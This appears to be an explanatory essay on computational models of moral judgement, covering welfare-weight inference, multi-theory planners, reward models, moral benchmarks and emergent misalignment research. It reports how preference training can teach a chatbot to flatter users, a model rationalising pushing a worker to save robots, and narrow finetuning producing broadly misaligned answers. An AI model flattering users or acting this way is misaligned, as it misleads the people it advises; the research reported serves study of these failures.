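In one experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters make such choices and predicted what each would do next. The characters were utilitarian, selfish, competitive or self-harming. The researchers' model starts with a range of possible weights and shifts its confidence after each choice, as Anna's observer did. They compared it with other models by an error score, on which lower is better:

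| Model | Error in matching participants' predictions |
|---|---|
| Updates a continuous range of weights | 5,811 |
| Best model that sorts people into a few types | about 8,470 |
| Never learns from what it observes | 10,684 |
| Uses only the latest choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |
| Sorts people into good and evil | 14,640 |

Participants therefore seem to have judged the characters by degree. The good-and-evil model was at a disadvantage, because the researchers did not adjust its starting assumptions to fit the participants, as they did for the best type-based model.

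In the other experiment, 73 students played with one another and took turns choosing and predicting. Each payoff was between 1 and 5 points. The researchers compared 526 formulas for the chooser's utility. The best formula had separate weights for the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead, and three numbers that set how sharply people reacted to larger amounts.

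A formula needs a separate weight on the other player's payoff, which Stanley and colleagues call altruism, to distinguish spite from competitiveness. Suppose that Carl enjoys other people's losses, while Dora only enjoys being ahead. Both will prefer "5 for me, 1 for you" to "5 for me, 3 for you". But between "1 for me, 3 for you" and "1 for me, 5 for you", Carl prefers the first, while Dora has no preference because she is behind either way. A formula without an altruism term has to describe Carl as extremely competitive. Across 178 pairs of otherwise identical formulas, including the term improved the score by 448 points on average, even after a penalty for complexity. The researchers treat a difference of 10 as decisive.

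Even with an altruism term, a model sometimes cannot separate the two motives. If Dora minded being behind exactly as much as she enjoyed being ahead, a simple formula that attributed all her choices to spite could explain them equally well.

A third of the students put a negative weight on the other player's payoff. Stanley and colleagues take this as evidence that malice towards strangers is fairly common, but they acknowledge that some players may have been acting strategically because they expected to meet again. The average altruism weight was close to zero, so errors in estimating individual weights could make some indifferent people look spiteful. The students earned course credit and played for points, which may have made spite seem harmless.

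The researchers also report that typical choosers valued their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. This figure averages the ratios of 30 students who gave positive weight to both payoffs. On average, the same students gave their own payoff about three quarters of the combined weight, a ratio of only three to one. A few students who gave others almost no weight probably raised the average ratio to nine.

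Much of the students' generosity seems to have come from a dislike of being ahead. Economists call this "guilt", but Stanley and colleagues think the name is misleading, because a person can dislike being ahead without believing she has wronged anyone.

An observer can learn something about a person's character from these weights that the outcome of a single act does not reveal. A weight on other people's payoffs is close to what Hutcheson meant by benevolence. But Stanley and colleagues treat altruism as at most one ingredient of goodness, and they deliberately leave out intentions, reciprocity, reputation and social norms. If Anna shares her tokens out of kindness and another player shares his because he promised to, the model may assign them the same weights. Cushman's participants cared a great deal about what an agent believed and wanted, so they would probably want to know more before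 judging either player.

### Planning with several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that evaluates each plan separately by several moral theories, rather than expressing all of morality as a single sum of welfare. For a welfare theory, the planner might assign numbers to deaths, while for a theory about theft it might record only whether a plan breaks the law.

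In their example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will not get more for two hours. He can steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If he steals it now, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die. If he waits, Carla is safe, but he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. Each death counts as −10.

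| | Steal now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | −5 | −8.4 |
| Breaks the law | Yes | No |

The welfare theory favours stealing and the theory about theft favours waiting, so the planner still needs a way to combine them. If the people responsible for the planner rank one theory above the other, it follows the higher-ranked one. For theories ranked equally, Kolker and colleagues adapt a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who suggested judging a decision by how it would look afterwards, given what one knew at the time. A company that funds a promising drug need not regret its decision if the drug fails, but if it had made cosmetics instead, it might regret missing the chance to save lives.

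In the planner, a theory objects to an outcome if another plan could have led to something better and was expected to do better. Kolker and colleagues add up, over all the theories, the probability that a plan ends in an outcome open to objection. If Hal is choosing only between stealing now and waiting, the totals are:

- Wait: 0.84 from the welfare theory + 0 from the theory about theft = 0.84
- Steal now: 0 from the welfare theory + 1 from the theory about theft = 1

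Waiting has the lower total, so the planner chooses it. But the result depends on how many theories are included. Under this way of adding up objections, a second welfare theory that agreed with the first would raise the total for waiting to 1.68, and the planner would recommend theft even though nothing about Hal or Carla had changed.

In a more detailed version of the case, Kolker and colleagues used one theory that counts harm to Hal and another that counts harm to Carla. When the two ranked equally, the planner chose a plan with an expected value of −8.9 for Hal and −1.1 for Carla. When Carla's theory ranked first, the values were −10.2 and 0. The planner therefore needed the ranking as well as information about outcomes to choose a plan, much as utilitarianism needs a rule for combining different people's well-being.

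Kolker and colleagues also describe an alternative by Ecoffet and Lehman, in which each theory has a limited number of votes to use over time. The theory's influence depends on how much confidence people have in it. This replaces the ranking with degrees of confidence that somebody still has to supply.

### What the designers put in

Each model depends on moral choices that its designers made before it computed anything:

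| Model | Whose welfare counts | How the weights work | What counts as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Anyone in one of six relationships | Positive and adding up to one, apart from personal attachments | Higher weighted welfare |
| Stanley and colleagues | The two players | Free to be positive or negative | Whatever the chooser prefers |
| Kolker and colleagues | Whoever the chosen theories mention | A ranking of the theories | Fewer objections from the theories |

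These choices can matter a great deal. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, a person can wish someone harm only through a personal hatred, not through her general weights. If Stanley and colleagues are right about their students, the model leaves out a common attitude to strangers.

However, a weight on someone's welfare is only a parameter, not a moral disposition. If Anna's w is −0.5 rather than 0.5, she wants Ben to have less, and an observer can infer this from her choices by the same method. But the calculation does not show that the negative weight is worse than the positive one. To disapprove of her, the observer must also care about what weights people have. Even then, he might wish she were kinder without thinking that she had done wrong, just as someone can think it better to give Ben 4 tokens without thinking it wrong to keep 5.

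Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that people start with some inclination to care about others, which they regard as part of the universal core of human morality. This inclination is a form of concern rather than approval. Their model needs it because a learner who valued nobody would have no inclination to move her own weights towards anyone else's, so she could not begin to learn from a caregiver.

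The penalty for breaking a rule comes closer to a moral disposition, because it counts against an act regardless of its effect on anyone's welfare. It could still be reducible if people acquire it by ordinary learning, as Cushman and Crockett proposed for the aversion to pushing. A designer who doesn't want to model that learning can write the penalties by hand or fit them to people's verdicts, but then the model contains moral labels.

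## Machine models trained on people's moral verdicts

A designer can collect people's moral verdicts and train a model to predict them, without having to specify welfare weights and penalties or explain why an act is wrong. The result is a *value model*, a learned function that scores actions, outcomes or answers as better or worse. Training usually starts from a language model, a program that has already learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to follow others. The designer gives the model a description of an action, compares its output with people's verdict, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its next output closer to the verdict. After many thousands of examples, the model can score actions that nobody has labelled.

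### Early models of moral judgement

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing language models on morality. In one part, online workers wrote short stories in which the narrator does something that either is or isn't clearly wrong, and a model has to classify each story. Another part contains no moral verdicts. Workers ranked pairs of events, such as biting into a sour apple and biting into a detergent capsule, by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. The model learns to score each event, and it succeeds if the more pleasant event gets the higher score.

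The stories come with moral verdicts, while the rankings are simple assessments of outcomes. If a model trained only on how events feel to the people in them could predict the verdicts, this would be some evidence that welfare estimates are enough to reproduce moral judgements.

Hendrycks and colleagues left hard cases out of the collection, so it cannot help with them. They avoided divisive topics, had several workers relabel each example, and discarded any example the workers disagreed on. The secret loan might well have been discarded. The workers came only from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

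In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Delphi gave the correct verdict on 92.8 per cent of new examples from the same collection, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model without this training. It could also take context into account, classing killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. But Jiang and colleagues also found biases and inconsistencies.

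Delphi's developers describe it as having a "moral sense", but it is not one as Hutcheson meant the phrase, since general learning from labelled examples explains what Delphi does. This explanation does not show that people lack a moral sense, because Delphi may have learned to copy verdicts that people reached by using one. Similarly, a colour-blind man may learn to tell very accurately which fruits other people call red, but the people who taught him could see the colour.

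Delphi is also weak evidence against the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, because it learned from far more labelled examples than a small child receives. To test the argument, researchers would need to train a model on roughly what a three-year-old has seen and heard.

### How preferences become scores

Developers of chatbots usually collect a different kind of verdict. They show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model*, a value model that gives each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choices:

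P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score a − score b)))

P is the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. This is the same formula that Anna's observer used to infer how much she cared about Ben. If the two answers have equal scores, P is 50 per cent. If a scores one point higher than b, P is 73 per cent, and if it scores three points higher, P is 95 per cent.

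Suppose a borrower asks a chatbot whether she may keep a miser's money. Answer a praises her unusual moral insight and tells her to keep it. Answer b plainly tells her to repay. If 73 of 100 raters choose the flattering answer, training settles as follows. Each time a rater chooses a, the model widens a's lead by an amount proportional to 1 − P, which is how far the choice exceeded the prediction. Each time a rater chooses b, it narrows the lead by an amount proportional to P. The two pushes cancel when:

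73 × (1 − P) = 27 × P

P = 0.73

So the flattering answer ends up one point ahead. Like model-free learning, the rule works by prediction error.

The developer then trains a chatbot to produce answers that score highly, and it learns to flatter. Nothing in the training marks this as a mistake, because the data contain only the raters' choices. The raters may have chosen answer A because they thought it correct or because they enjoyed the praise.

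The scores also omit two things that matter to a moral judgement: whether the raters disagreed, and whether an answer is wrong or only worse than another. The flattering answer gets the same one-point lead whether 73 raters firmly favour it and 27 firmly oppose it, or all 100 are unsure and lean slightly towards it. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so no particular score separates right from wrong.

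### When approval is the standard

Burnet wanted a further test of whether his moral sense was right, and a reward model needs one for the same reason. The model is trained to predict raters' approval. If a developer tests it on new comparisons made by the same raters, it passes by predicting their taste for flattery. Similarly, a model trained on the verdicts of slave owners could pass a test set by slave owners. Delphi's 92.8 per cent is a result of this kind, since it measures agreement with the sort of verdicts Delphi was trained on.

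Training on moral verdicts becomes more circular when a model supplies the labels. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes current training methods as rewarding answers that human raters, or AI systems standing in for them, judge ethically appropriate. Suppose a developer uses the reward model above to label new pairs of answers for a second model. If the first model always picks the answer with the higher score, it will pick the flattering one every time. The second model is then trained on labels that favour flattery 100 times out of 100, whereas the human raters favoured it 73 times, and the flattering answer's lead keeps growing for as long as training continues. If the first model instead picks the flattering answer at random with a probability of 73 per cent, the second only copies the raters' original preference. Neither labelling method shows whether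 the raters were right.

One reply is to train the model on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a model, instead of raters, judges each answer by a list of principles. People can read and dispute a list, which they can hardly do with a million separate choices. But somebody still has to approve the principles, and a model has to decide what they require in each case. Jiang and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed revising principles that conflict with considered judgements and rejecting common judgements that conflict with well-supported principles. This can expose many errors, but even when the judgements and principles agree with each other, someone in Burnet's position can still ask whether they are right.

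Another reply is to test whether a model contradicts itself. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three fairly small models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. They asked each model three versions of a question about the same scenario, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked each pair for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the scenario and the school of thought. Each model produced only three pairs per scenario, so a high percentage can come from a handful of comparisons. Nokhiz and colleagues also varied the moral tension slightly between versions, so some of the differences may have been reasonable. A contradiction does show that something has gone wrong, but the test would not detect a model that consistently approved of malice.

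A developer could also check the chatbot's advice against its consequences, for example by finding out a year later how borrowers who took it had fared. This would catch flattering advice that got them into trouble. But as in Hutcheson's case of the compassionate man, new facts can correct a verdict without supplying the standard used to reach it.

### Whether language models follow outcomes or rules

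Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's poor results that developers needed to teach models morality explicitly. Later models did much better without a dataset made specifically to teach morality. Zhu and Lazar (2026) write in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that training on internet text, then on instructions and human feedback, was enough to give language models at least a certain kind of moral reasoning. Researchers can therefore ask whether these models' verdicts and reasons follow outcomes or rules.

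Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models from several major developers 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The model had to choose which of two groups to save. The groups contained from one to five people and differed in such features as age, sex and social status. Another language model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types, eight of which counted as consequentialist (such as saving more lives) and eight as deontological (such as treating everyone equally). The researchers asked for the reasons before the choice in some trials and after it in others. These are the averages across models, with the researchers' scale converted to percentages:

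| | Reasons that were consequentialist | Score for saving the larger group (1 = always) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, then choice | 52.6% | 0.79 |
| Choice first, then reasons | 61.5% | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues say that reasoning before a choice tends to favour deontological principles. This is true only in comparison with explanations given afterwards, because reasoning before a choice was almost evenly split on average, with a slight lean towards consequences. When models chose first, their explanations mentioned outcomes more often, yet their choices saved fewer people, so these explanations are a poor guide to what produced the choices.

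The classification is also debatable. The researchers count "save the vulnerable" as deontological, but someone might want to save a child first because a child has more to lose. They count treating everyone equally as deontological too, yet models that often gave this reason also tended to save the larger group. A person who gives every life equal weight and adds up the lives is reasoning as a utilitarian.

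Training on people's preferences seems to affect a model's moral reasons and choices differently. Samway and colleagues compared four language models before and after they were trained directly on people's preferred answers. After training, three of the four gave more deontological reasons, but all four were more likely to save the larger group.

Saving five pedestrians instead of one rarely requires anyone to break a moral rule, so these dilemmas reveal little about what models do when rules and outcomes conflict. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested such conflicts with 90 dilemmas and ten small or medium-sized models. In some trials the model received only the dilemma, and in others it also received an ordered list of priorities. One list put reducing the number of people harmed first, and another put avoiding direct physical harm to a person above reducing total harm.

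Without a list, nine of the ten models behaved most like the second one. Their answers to the trolley dilemmas resembled people's. All ten diverted the trolley in over 90 per cent of runs, but nine refused to push the man in more than half of them, even when their instructions were to minimise the number of people harmed. Most would also let five patients die rather than kill a healthy one for his organs. Some models were better than others at following the instructions. Across all the dilemmas and lists, models made the wrong choice by the list's standard, both with and without the list, in 14.0 to 27.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

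Singh and colleagues suggest that training has taught the models to avoid words associated with direct harm, because answers containing them received low scores. If so, the refusals resemble the learned aversion to pushing that Cushman and Crockett proposed. But the models have also learned from human writing, including discussions of the footbridge dilemma, and may be repeating the usual answer. The best way to separate these explanations would be to give each model the same unfamiliar dilemmas before and after preference training.

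The refusals are failures only by the standard of following instructions. Someone who agrees with Thomson about the footbridge will think the models that refused were right. The results also come from models with at most 26 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Singh and colleagues warn that the most capable models may behave differently.

### Whether reasons match choices

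In one of the dilemmas by Singh and colleagues, a fire threatens a maintenance worker and four prototype robots. The instructions put preventing harm to humans first and preventing harm to robots second. One model's answer was to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots, on the grounds that they could help with future rescues. Singh and colleagues treat this as a rationalisation, because the answer appeals to human safety to justify violating the first priority. It could also be a bad forecast of outcomes, since nothing in the scenario indicates that the robots will rescue anyone.

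Kasat and colleagues looked for such mismatches in more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six dilemmas. One dilemma was about breaking a promise, and another was about a man whose wife will die without a drug he cannot afford. Other language models assigned each answer to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the first stage people want to avoid punishment, at the fourth they obey rules that keep society in order, and at the sixth they appeal to universal principles.

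The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with about 20 per cent for people, according to the figures the researchers use. About half of people's reasoning belongs to the fourth stage, compared with only 10 per cent of the models'. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. The models' reasons and choices were strongly associated overall, but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call the general pattern *moral ventriloquism*, meaning that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it.

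The comparison with people shows that models' answers mention rights and principles unusually often, but it is weaker evidence about how the models reason. A lecturer in ethics might use such language in all six dilemmas and still think carefully about each. Matching choices to stages is also difficult, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. One man may refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison, and another because he respects the chemist's rights.

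Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what raters reward in preference training. A model may reach those stages only because the training and the test favour the same language, and the models acting as judges had been trained similarly. As partial evidence against this, they note that a model tuned mainly for programming used a noticeably poorer moral vocabulary. That supports their claim that preference training supplies the moral language, but it does not show what that language leaves out.

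### How well language models reason

People who disagree about a verdict may still agree on what a good argument should consider. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, therefore tests reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require an answer to mention someone the decision affects, or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a language model checks whether an answer meets it.

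On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9 per cent of those for logical reasoning, which concern how different considerations fit together. (These averages are calculated from the figures for each model. The paper's text gives somewhat lower ones.) When told to reason by a particular theory, models did about equally well with Kant's deontology (65.9 per cent) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8 per cent). They could evidently produce either kind of argument on request, so an argument in one style is weak evidence of which considerations guide a model when nobody has asked for a theory.

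Zhu and Lazar think these results underestimate the models. An answer can be good without mentioning everything on an expert's list, so they asked the models to write the criteria, as the experts had done. On a sample of 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria captured 89.0 per cent of the content of the experts' criteria, and GPT-5.4's captured 88.0 per cent. The same models' ordinary answers had scored about 70. The models also raised many points that the experts had not, though a large share of these were general advice about framing a problem or taking practical steps.

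This is good evidence that models can list morally relevant considerations. But Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, captured 81.2 per cent, so the task may be fairly easy. The difficulty in the secret loan is deciding which considerations should prevail, since they are also easy to list.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. Some combined several requirements, and others assumed one particular line of argument, contrary to the experts' instructions. GPT-5.4 rewrote criteria it classified as too narrow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together they changed 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria they examined. A third model then regraded the old answers, and the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

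Some of the original criteria probably needed rewriting. But models wrote, revised and graded this test for models, which is the validation circle in evaluation rather than in training. The new test also separates models less well. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0 on it, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Independent philosophers could compare the two versions of each criterion, without knowing which was which, to find out whether the rewriting removed flaws or useful demands. They could also write answers for the same judge to grade, since a score of 70 is hard to interpret without human scores for comparison.

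### What narrow training can change

Several experiments have found that training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others, which we would not expect if its moral conduct were a collection of separate habits. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Betley and colleagues showed that further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

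The same paper describes training Llama-3.3-70B further on risky financial data. Before this training, none of the model's answers to the test questions counted as misaligned, meaning contrary to how a well-behaved assistant should act, but afterwards 40.7 per cent did. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

The researchers then tried to repair the retrained model by *steering*. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model and added it to the retrained model's activity as it wrote. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, well above where it had started, but 24.2 and 20.8 per cent of the answers were still misaligned. A single setting for honesty therefore cannot explain everything that the financial data changed.

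*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions these would be. The training changed this activity on both the training examples and the test questions, and the two changes had a moderate to high overlap. This suggests that the narrow training altered something the model uses in many situations, but that its effect depends on what the model had learned earlier.

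These experiments are evidence for a general disposition in one sense, since training in one area changed conduct in others. But the disposition is learned, because training produced the change, and nothing suggests that it is irreducible. It may not be specifically moral either. Language models are trained on many texts in which the same kind of character gives reckless advice, lies and acts with malice. Further training on reckless advice may make a model more likely to write as that character would. The uneven results fit this explanation, because such a character would have more to say on some questions than on others.

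A tendency to behave well or badly is also different from a tendency to approve or disapprove. To tell them apart, researchers could show the retrained model its own financial advice, attributed to somebody else, and ask whether giving that advice was wrong. If the model condemned the advice, the narrow training would have changed its conduct but not its verdicts, as in adults with acquired sociopathy who can still state the rules they break. If it approved, the training would have changed its verdicts too, and researchers could test whether it had also begun to approve of cruelty and broken promises.
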